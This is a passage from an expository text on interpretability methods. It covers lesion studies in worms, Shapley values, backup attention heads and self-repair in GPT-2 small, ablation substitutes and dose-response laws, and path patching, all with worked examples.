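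*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2020) looked for the neural equivalent in a tiny roundworm whose wiring biologists have mapped. In one clear case from earlier experiments, worms missing either the AVA or the AVD neurons could still crawl backwards, but worms missing both could not. Removing pairs is not always enough to expose redundancy. When experimenters destroyed four particular classes of chemical-sensing neurons, larvae entered a hardy stage normally reserved for harsh conditions, whatever their surroundings. Destroying smaller subsets of the four did not have this effect.

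Nobody has tested all combinations in living worms, so Towlson and Barabási calculated them. They took 279 neurons, which form 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triplets, and deleted each combination from the wiring diagram. For each they worked out how many muscles the touch-sensing neurons could still control independently. In the intact worm the number is 89. Twenty neurons lower it when deleted alone. Among pairs that contain none of those twenty, only 58 lower it, and the calculation also yielded 46 triplets. (The 58 appear to include one trivial pair, the two neurons that deliver the touch signal in the first place.)

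These predictions are about paths. The calculation counts a set of neurons as essential if deleting it reduces the number of independent signals that can travel from the touch neurons to the muscles. For example, two muscle cells near the tail receive input from only four neurons, which together probably carry three independent signals. Deleting either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals, enough for two muscles, while deleting both probably leaves one. The calculation doesn't consider what VA09 and VA10 compute. Ablation experiments on artificial networks instead measure a loss of performance and have to infer the paths from it.

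### A second removal that repairs the first

Sometimes a second lesion undoes the damage from the first. Neurologists call this the Sprague effect and first described it in cats. Fakhar and Hilgetag found it in their Space Invaders network, and it explains why neuron 0's connection to itself was critical although the neuron as a whole was not.

Neuron 0 represents the choice "no action". Its loop inhibits it, while input neuron −4 excites it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and wins the competition between actions, so the player mostly does nothing and the score collapses. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 does no harm on its own, and cutting it along with the loop removes that excitation, so the score recovers.

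On the scale of the toy networks, removing one unit of this pair has an effect of about 0.8, while removing the other unit or both together has an effect of about 0, so the interaction is again −0.8. A chain, two branches that meet in an AND, and a brake with the signal it restrains can therefore all have the same interaction, and only the effects of removing each unit alone distinguish the last case from the other two. The loop's large effect also does not come from losing information about the game.

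### Shapley values

A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets of removals. The Shapley value condenses them into one number per unit. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game fairly among the players. Applied to a network, it works as follows. Ablate every unit, restore the units one at a time in a random order, and record how much performance rises when unit i returns. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over all possible orders. In terms of subsets,

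φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(T with i) − V(T) ],

where V(T) is the network's performance with only the units in T intact, and the sum runs over every set T that does not contain i.

The values of all the units add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one. A unit that never makes a difference gets zero. Two units get equal values if swapping one for the other never changes performance, whichever other units are present. A unit's value for two tests together is the sum of its values for each test. No other formula has all four properties.

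For a network with two units the formula reduces to

φᵤ = E(u) + I(u, v) / 2.

The independent contributors in the table therefore get 0.3 and 0.4, the same as their single effects. Each unit in the chain and each branch gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and each mutual backup gets 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. This corrects both errors that come from single removals. Backups get credit, and the three units of the full chain get 0.27 each, which adds up to 0.8 instead of 2.4. But the chain, the backups and the branches now have identical scores, so the Shapley value loses the information about paths that the interaction partly preserved.

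The formula can't distinguish a computing unit from a relay either, even with more data. The chain works only if e and u are both present, so removing one always has the same effect on performance as removing the other. Because the formula must give interchangeable units equal credit, the unit that computes the AND gets exactly as much as the unit that copies it.

Researchers first turned to multiple lesions because single ones overlook redundancy. In *Who Does What?* (2000), Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a ten-neuron network with redundant neurons that single removals failed to detect. They then gave each neuron a contribution, added up the contributions of the intact neurons, and used a curve that never falls to convert the total into predicted performance. Because the curve can stay flat, it can account for a floor effect. Fitted to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of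 lesions, the model predicted performance on 230 test combinations almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998). The method had the same aim as later Shapley analyses.

Shapley analysis has since become a standard way to treat data from several lesions. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* uses 150 brain areas as the players, plus one for the rest of the brain, in case something outside the chosen areas contributes. In the Space Invaders network, Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important, which single removals had missed, and traced this to the neuron's loop. It gave the connection from neuron −4 a strongly negative value. But Fakhar and Hilgetag had to record the neurons' activity to discover the competition between "no action" and the other choices. They note that a Shapley value does not show what a unit computes.

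The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Exact values require testing every subset, so researchers sample orders of removal instead. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for a network of only 19 neurons, and cut this to 100 when they calculated interactions between pairs of connections. But in simulated brain networks, *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* found that 1,000 orders gave practically the same values as 10,000.

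Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, extended the method to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 convolutional channels, using mean ablation. Besides sampling, they saved computation in two ways. They removed channels in a random order and stopped once performance fell below a threshold, because further removals are uninformative once the network no longer works (the floor effect). They also stopped sampling a channel once its estimate was certain enough to place it inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, this second step cut the samples per channel from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most channels.

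Removing the ten channels with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also calculated values for single classes, such as zebras. Removing the channels with high values for a class harmed performance on that class more than removing the channels that had done the most harm individually, which suggests that interactions between channels matter in practice. Most of the top 100 channels lie towards the beginning of the network, where a high value is as ambiguous as a large effect from removing one channel, so these results don't show that the top channels do the important computing.

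### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups in a language model are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In the rest of this section, "the margin" means this difference.

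Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers contribute most directly to the answer. They attend from the last word of the prompt to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, they were surprised that the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to contribute more to the right answer. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names, and two favour the wrong name.

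*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the interaction between the two groups using zero ablation and a single sentence template, for which the intact margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Single-head effects added up | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group reduces the model's margin by little more than a tenth, while removing both reduces it by half. The joint effect is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single-head effects. If each group counts as one unit, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, as expected when two groups back each other up. The scale is unlikely to explain this interaction, because the margin is a difference between logits and was still far from zero.

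The eight backups account for only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after they removed the name movers. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that normally lower the right name's score, and some of the rise among the other 133 may come from such heads lowering it less.

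Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that have backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that backups can arise without dropout. They gave factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays, to a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer, replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured again. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution and partly made up for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

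McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. Without compensation, the effect should be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. In other experiments too, if a unit contributes a lot directly but removing it does little harm, something downstream is probably compensating.

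A network can partly compensate for a removed unit without another unit taking over its job. McGrath and colleagues noticed that some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred answer, and that they lowered it less when an earlier attention layer contributed less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identified this reduced erasure as one mechanism of self-repair and layer normalisation as another. Removing a large contribution can shrink the divisor used in normalisation, which amplifies the remaining contributions and partly restores the score. Removing the name movers may also release the backups from something that held them back, rather than switch them on.

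### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 joint removals, and the IOI backups replace a group of three heads, not a single head. Gong and colleagues proposed conditional co-ablation, a search that takes less computation but requires the researcher to already know the primary set P, here the three name movers. For every other head u, it compares the effect of removing u from the intact model with the effect of removing u after P has been removed.

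Let z be the model's logits for all possible next tokens, with a subscript for whatever is missing. The two effects are

δ(u) = z − z₋ᵤ and δ(u | P) = z₋ₚ − z₋ₚ,₋ᵤ,

and the score is the growth in their size:

score(u) = M(δ(u | P)) − M(δ(u)).

M measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the average over prompts of the variance of that change across all tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, and M is zero in that case. Computing M does not require a list of correct answers.

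Before M is applied, the difference δ(u | P) − δ(u) is the interaction between u and P, computed for each logit with P treated as one unit. It therefore includes effects that appear only when all three name movers are missing. Scoring the 141 candidate heads takes 283 runs through the prompts, half as many as testing each candidate with each name mover separately.

Gong and colleagues also proved that scores taken from the intact network can miss a backup altogether. Their example is a network with the logits

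z = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w.

Here q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing, b is the activation of a backup, and w is the change in the logits that produces the behaviour. A second unit, n, is active but has no influence on anything. In the intact network, q = b = n = 1. The bracket then equals 1 whatever the value of b, so removing b changes nothing, just like removing n, and the derivative of the output with respect to each is zero. Any score based on a unit's activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone must therefore be the same for b and n. When the primary set is missing, q = 0 and the bracket equals b, so removing b destroys the behaviour, while removing n is still harmless.

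The proof shows that such networks are possible, not that trained models contain them. It also applies only to scores that evaluate each unit in isolation. On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues tested how well several scores separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidates. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

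| How the heads are ranked | Name movers removed? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | no | 0.603 |
| Best score based on gradients | no | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | compares both states | 0.941 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | no | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | no | 0.96 |

The effect after removal is a much weaker guide by itself than the comparison between the two states, because it mixes heads that have become important with heads that always were. But the last two rows show that researchers can also find these backups from the intact model alone, if they compare heads with the name movers or know what a backup should attend to. The advantage of conditional co-ablation is that it needs no theory about how the backups work.

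A method with a high AUC can also make mistakes at the top of its list. Only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were among the top 20. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight by removing the name movers, which might favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of five likely backups using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removal.

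Removing any three heads disturbs the model, so they also checked whether the name movers in particular were needed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these sets as P, the AUC averaged only 0.40 on new prompts, so the backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Layer normalisation does not cause this response, because holding its divisors at their normal values raised the AUC to 0.983.

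To test whether the selected heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs so they couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads. So at least some of the selected heads help compensate. The evidence that they match the known backups as a group is weaker. Removing the name movers and the selected heads gave a margin that differed by 0.99 on average from the margin after removing the name movers and the known backups. With random heads in place of the selected ones, the difference was 1.24, which is not much worse.

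The evidence is thinner outside the IOI task, the only one for which researchers have documented backups. In twelve tests on four kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the score and the amount of repair a head carried was positive eleven times, but it averaged only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tried eight other models, where P consisted of four induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Removing ten more heads chosen by the score did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, by a factor of 6.7 on average. A gradient-based score from the intact models did equally well, with a factor of 6.9, and one model with a factor above 22 inflated both averages. The large advantage on the IOI task may therefore be specific to backups that are almost silent until the primary heads are removed. The method also needs the researcher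 to supply the primary set, and it performs worse if that set is wrong: adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

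## How much depends on the value put in the unit's place?

Performance may fall after ablation because the unit is critical, because its path is critical, or because of the value that ablation puts in the unit's place. If later units never normally receive such a value, their response to it can lower performance.

### When the substitute does the damage

Suppose we add two units to the direct network, in which u computes the AND of two features. Unit k varies between 4.9 and 5.1 for reasons unrelated to either feature. Unit w reads k, and the output subtracts w:

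w = ReLU(4 − k), y = 0.2 + 0.8u − 0.2w.

Since k never falls below 4, w is always 0 and y is correct on every input. Setting k to zero makes w = 4, which lowers y from 1.0 to 0.2 when both features are present. The ablation effect is 0.8, as large as the effect of removing u, although k carries no information about the features. With mean or resample ablation, k stays near 5 and the effect is zero.

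The mean can mislead too. If k were +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half, its mean would be 0, a value it never takes, and a later part of the network might react badly to values near 0. Resampling k's activation from a different input would avoid this problem, but that activation carries information about the other input, which can cause another problem.

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of a unit's information and "spoofing" for the harm from a misleading substitute. In their example, a classifier relies on one unit to choose between two labels. If the unit's information is missing, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of about 0.69. If the unit instead takes the activation it has on the other kind of input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

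A value that is normal for one unit can still form an abnormal combination with the values of other units. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use this example to explain why replacing part of a network's activity tends to produce states the network never reaches on its own. They observed such departures with three widely used kinds of intervention. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

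In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how to detect the harmful cases. The pathways were silent on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later activations out of their normal range. The distance between the substituted activation and the nearest normal one poorly predicted which successful interventions relied on a hidden pathway (AUC at most 0.62). Holding later units within their normal ranges and checking whether the result survived worked better, but this was unreliable when only the combination of activations was unusual.

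In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on this when the search had to avoid the model's usual route. All these experiments were attempts to steer a model towards a particular answer, so they don't measure how often ablation causes this kind of harm.

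### How much the choice matters in practice

The most direct evidence against zero ablation comes from models in which researchers know the relevant units in advance. In the *InterpBench* (2024) models, zeroing units outside the known mechanism significantly affected accuracy, while mean and resample ablation of the same units had little or no effect. Like k, those units looked important only because of the value put in their place.

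Zero is a reasonable choice when it is close to the average of the values it replaces. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged models by setting weights, rather than activations, to zero. Using the mean weight instead changed the results very little, because the mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

The ranking of components by importance can also be more stable than the size of their effects. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall whether activations were replaced with zero, the mean or an activation from another prompt, but the size of the measured contrasts depended on the replacement.

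The choice can matter much more when a researcher removes most of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared the three substitutes on the parts his method had identified as responsible for a prediction. When he removed those parts, the results agreed to within seven percentage points. When he kept them and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better because they also deleted everything that normally lowers the predicted token's score, an effect unrelated to the parts he kept. This could raise the score above its level in the intact model.

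### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to reduce the harm from misleading values. It replaces the unit's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x with u = a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M(x with u = a) is its prediction when unit u is fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over the inputs. Li and Janson start from the unit's mean activation and adjust it by gradient descent, so the a* they find is approximate.

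Let g(a) be the average loss with the unit fixed at a, and let a* be the value that minimizes it. No substitute that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than a*. The expected loss under resample ablation is an average of g(a) over the sampled values, so it can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Since a* carries no more information about the input than zero or the mean does, any extra harm from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing.

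Li and Janson tested this on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on the same prompt with different random names. This keeps most of the context intact, but the replacement still depends on the input and can carry information about it.

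| Substitute | Mean ablation effect | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median unit) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median unit, the substituted value accounted for about two thirds of the harm from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation. The last column shows that optimal ablation's ranking of the units was the closest to counterfactual ablation's. Optimal ablation also does not require a matching prompt for each input.

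Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. A unit that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value. The fitted constants might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, which would make the ablated units look less important than they are. Li and Janson checked this by keeping random subnetworks and fitting constants for everything else. On the IOI task the loss was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for subnetworks chosen to perform well, so the constants could not do the task by themselves. This makes it unlikely that the constants activate such mechanisms on a large scale, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects.

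Later researchers have used the method to search for important subnetworks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits one constant per unit in advance and reuses these constants throughout the search. This saves computation, but the best constant for a unit depends on which other units are missing, so constants fitted one at a time may be poor substitutes when a researcher removes many units together.

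Another remedy is to train the network with dropout, so that later units learn to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing. But Li and Janson point out that this changes the network under study and encourages redundancy.

Optimal ablation also can't distinguish a critical unit from a critical path. The direct network and the chain network respond identically to any constant in place of u, so they have the same optimal constant and the same ablation effect. Replacing u with a constant changes what every later unit receives from it, so the method still removes u from all its paths at once.

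### Every substitute as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these substitutes on one scale. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single attribute, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

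In each model, one or two neurons had a large influence on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, its midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and its contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of +1 is the neuron's own activation, 0 is the midpoint between that and the partner's activation, and −1 is the partner's activation. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it signals the opposite class.

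Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. For the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 that would swap in the false statement's activation. For the false statement it is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but a pair whose two activations are close together can still get a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses of magnitude up to 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the class of the statement drawn.

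The same reasoning applies to optimal ablation, since it also uses one constant for all inputs. If a second pair has activations of 9 and 7, no constant is neutral for both pairs. Setting the unit to each pair's midpoint solves this, but requires paired prompts, and the midpoint still carries whatever information the two prompts share.

### The nested intervention and the straight line

Ahmad and colleagues wanted to know how later parts of the model respond as the core's signal weakens. They studied individual directions, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in an amount that depends on the input. Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were components of attention heads or MLP blocks. They chose the directions from the weights alone, looking for vectors that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "fake".

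The experiment nests one intervention inside another. The researchers first hold the core at dose λ. In this altered model, they then replace the later direction's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core is also held at dose λ relative to that statement. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the direction's contribution, E(λ). It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose that

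E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how the contribution depends on the core's signal, and "own" is what remains at the neutral dose, with a separate value for true and false statements. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is reinforcing. (Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay, but it need not be a unit that merely passes information on.)

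| Model | Core neurons | Share of margin lost at dose −1 | Later directions tested | Follow the law | Counterweights / reinforcing | R² on held-out doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 18 / 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 17 | 14 / 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 14 | 9 / 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 19 | 11 / 8 | 0.65 |

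Ahmad and colleagues attribute 52.7 to 56.6% of the total effect to the core. They got that figure by inverting the core's signal (dose −1), which is a stronger intervention than removing it. If the margin changes linearly with the dose, removing the core would reduce the margin by only about half as much. Even with the signal inverted, the average verdict was still correct in all four models.

Of the 81 directions, 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as reinforcing directions. A direction counted if its slope reliably differed from zero, even if the line fitted poorly. Tests at held-out doses give better evidence for a line. The researchers fitted the line at +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½, where it explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The median error was 9% of a direction's range.

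These doses lie between the fitted ones, so many smooth curves would pass the same test. A quadratic curve predicted them better, although it barely changed the slopes. Beyond −1, the response levels off for most directions, and the law no longer holds. The law is therefore a good approximation within the normal range of the core's activations, but zero ablation often falls outside that range.

### Is compensation released or activated?

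One neuron in Mistral lowers the verdict margin by about 0.8 in the intact model. Its fitted line puts the reduction at about 0.4 when the core is neutral and almost zero when the core is inverted. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the neuron was already opposing the core and that ablation only weakened this opposition. On their account, this is what researchers have been calling self-repair. A researcher who only compared the model before and after an ablation would see the neuron's contribution rise and might conclude that it was compensating for the damage.

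Gong and colleagues instead describe dormant backups, which matter little until the primary units are gone. An ordinary ablation can't separate these accounts, because it compares only two states. Three invented units make the problem clear:

| Later unit | Contribution at dose +1 (intact) | At dose +½ | At dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition that weakens | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Silent backup that takes over gradually | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
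| Silent backup that switches on below +½ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each unit's contribution rises by 0.4 between the intact model and the neutral dose. The intermediate dose identifies the unit with a threshold, but the other two units both follow a straight line and differ only in their contribution to the intact model.

The network in Gong and colleagues' proof belongs in the middle row. Its backup b contributes in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the strength of the primary set. As q falls from 1 to 0, the contribution of b rises linearly from zero. A linear response is therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but not against a backup that is silent in the intact network.

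The case for release is strongest for the large counterweights in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, which measurably oppose the right verdict before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' base versions, before instruction tuning. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the directions they checked. The size of a direction's slope correlated with how closely its input weights matched the vector the core writes (0.55 to 0.82 across the models). This suggests the connection exists before ablation, although the match predicted the direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

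Some of their other directions look more like gradual backups. Several in Llama had reliably negative slopes even though they contributed almost nothing to the intact model, but their effects were only a few thousandths of a logit. One direction in Mistral already supported the right verdict and supported it more as the core weakened. Its slope makes it a counterweight, but "released opposition" doesn't describe it well because it wasn't opposing the verdict to begin with.

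The IOI task allows a more direct comparison. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the core and tested ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. One head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, and was already known to suppress the name the model is about to predict. This fits the release account well, because that head has less to suppress when the name movers' signal weakens.

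Five of the seven heads they class as backup name movers also followed the law, but with much shallower slopes, from −0.02 to −0.13. The known backups as a group already favoured the right name in Gong and colleagues' intact model, so their increased contribution can't be only a loss of opposition. The increase may still come from a standing connection. Across the ten heads, the slopes were steeper where the core's output matched the weights that determine what a head attends to (correlation 0.82). The name movers may therefore normally draw these heads' attention away from the right name.

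The two accounts can both be true, even within one network. A suppressing head can suppress less while a nearly inactive backup head compensates, and either response can be gradual. Ahmad and colleagues say they have not ruled out units that become active only after ablation. Their method of choosing directions could also miss such units, since it required a recognisable link to words about truth. A more decisive test would measure the heads found by conditional co-ablation at several doses, along with their contributions to the intact model.

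The evidence for the law so far comes from true-or-false verdicts at a single answer token in four models, plus ten heads on one task in GPT-2 small. The IOI result is somewhat fragile, because two of the later heads no longer pass the test if the researchers leave out the intact model's data. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that released counterweights might also explain why models partly recover after someone removes their tendency to refuse requests or makes them unlearn a fact, but they have not tested this.

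Varying the dose also does not show where the network computes the verdict. A core neuron could combine the evidence itself or pass on a verdict from earlier units. The dose curves would be the same, because in both cases changing the neuron's activation alters the signal on all its outgoing paths.

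## How can one path be cut while the unit's other paths stay intact?

If a unit feeds the output both directly and through another unit, ablating it disrupts both routes, so a researcher can't tell how much of the harm came through each. Statisticians faced the same problem in medicine and the social sciences. Path patching, which separates the routes in a neural network, builds on their definitions of direct and indirect effects.

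### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard example is the birth-control pill, which affects the risk of blood clots (thrombosis) in two ways. It raises the risk by changing the chemistry of the blood, and it lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which also promotes clots. The total effect is the change in risk from taking the pill, through all paths. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines the effect along one path roughly as the change that would follow if only that path transmitted the change in the cause. Both path effects could be large even if the total were close to zero.

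Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, gave definitions that also work in non-linear systems. Suppose a cause X changes from a reference value x* to a new value x, and affects an outcome Y both directly and through an intermediate variable Z. Write Y(x, Z(x*)) for the outcome when X has its new value but Z keeps the value it would have had under x*. Then

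total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)),

direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)),

indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)).

In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in general they don't. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero, because an untreated patient takes no aspirin and the drug alone does nothing. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the total effect is a full recovery.

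Holding Z constant isolates the direct effect, but we can't isolate the indirect effect the same way, because the direct path has no variable on it to hold constant. Pearl solved this by changing the inputs each variable receives instead of changing the variable itself. To find the effect along chosen paths, he gave each variable new values along the edges in those paths and reference values along all other edges. He called the result a path-specific effect.

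Activation patching measures an indirect effect, with the patched unit as the mediator Z. This effect includes every path through the unit, because every later unit that takes input from it receives the new activation. Replacing the activation with a constant (ablation) also combines the paths, for the same reason.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for their work on GPT-2 small. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths in any network. They illustrate it with a two-block residual network, which has four paths:

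A = x + f₀(x), y = A + f₁(A).

For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = 3a. If x = 1, then A = 3 and y = 12. If x = 0, then y = 0. Path patching takes four steps.

1. Choose a reference input, whose behaviour is under study, and a counterfactual input to compare it with. Here they are 1 and 0.
2. Copy every part of the graph that has several readers, so that each reader has its own copy. Each path then starts from its own copy of the input, and the network becomes y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.
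3. Feed the counterfactual input to the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant, and the reference input to the rest.
4. Compare the output with that of the intact network on the reference input.

Cutting one path at a time gives the following results.

| Path | Copy of the input set to 0 | Output | Fall from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → y | x₀ | 11 | 1 |
| x → f₀ → y | x₁ | 10 | 2 |
| x → f₁ → y | x₂ | 9 | 3 |
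| x → f₀ → f₁ → y | x₃ | 6 | 6 |

Setting f₀ to zero everywhere lowers the output from 12 to 4, an ablation effect of 8. Path patching splits this effect into 2 from f₀'s direct path to the output and 6 from its path through f₁.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by its average unexplained effect, or AUE:

AUE = average of δ(G(r), G_H(r, c)).

Here G(r) is the intact network's output on reference input r, and G_H(r, c) is its output when the supposedly unimportant paths receive the counterfactual c. The function δ measures the difference between them. Dividing by the average total effect (ATE), which is the difference when every path receives the counterfactual, gives

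proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE.

To test the hypothesis that f₁ does not use f₀, a researcher would cut the path from f₀ to f₁. The output changes by 6 out of a possible 12, so the hypothesis explains 50% of the total effect. Cutting the direct path from f₀ to the output changes the output by only 2, so the hypothesis that f₀ has no direct influence on the output explains 83%. The proportion explained can also be negative. If two paths contribute +5 and −4, the total effect is 1, but cutting the −4 path changes the output by 4, so the proportion explained is −300%.

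A perfect score doesn't show that a set of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical units whose majority value determines the output. With five such units, the paths through any three explain the output fully, although all five contribute.

Path patching also does not show what the units on a path compute. In the chain network, the path effects would be the same whether e or u combined the two features.

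### When path effects don't add up

The four effects in the table add up to 12 only because both blocks are linear. Suppose f₁ responds only to values above 2:

f₁(a) = 3 · max(0, a − 2).

On the reference input, A is still 3, so f₁ = 3 and y = 6. Cutting the path from f₀ to f₁ lowers the input of f₁ to 1, and cutting the direct path from x to f₁ lowers it to 2. In both cases f₁ falls to 0 and y falls to 3. Cutting both paths together also lowers y by 3, so their interaction is 3 − (3 + 3) = −3. The four single-path effects now add up to 9, although the total effect is 6.

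Ablating f₀ has a total effect of 5, which is still the sum of its path effects, 2 through the direct path and 3 through f₁. These effects add because the two paths meet again only at the output, where their contributions are summed. The effects of the two paths that meet inside f₁ do not add. In a transformer, paths meet at attention heads, MLP neurons and layer normalisation, none of which is linear, so the effects of individual paths need not sum to the total effect.

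### Testing an account of induction heads
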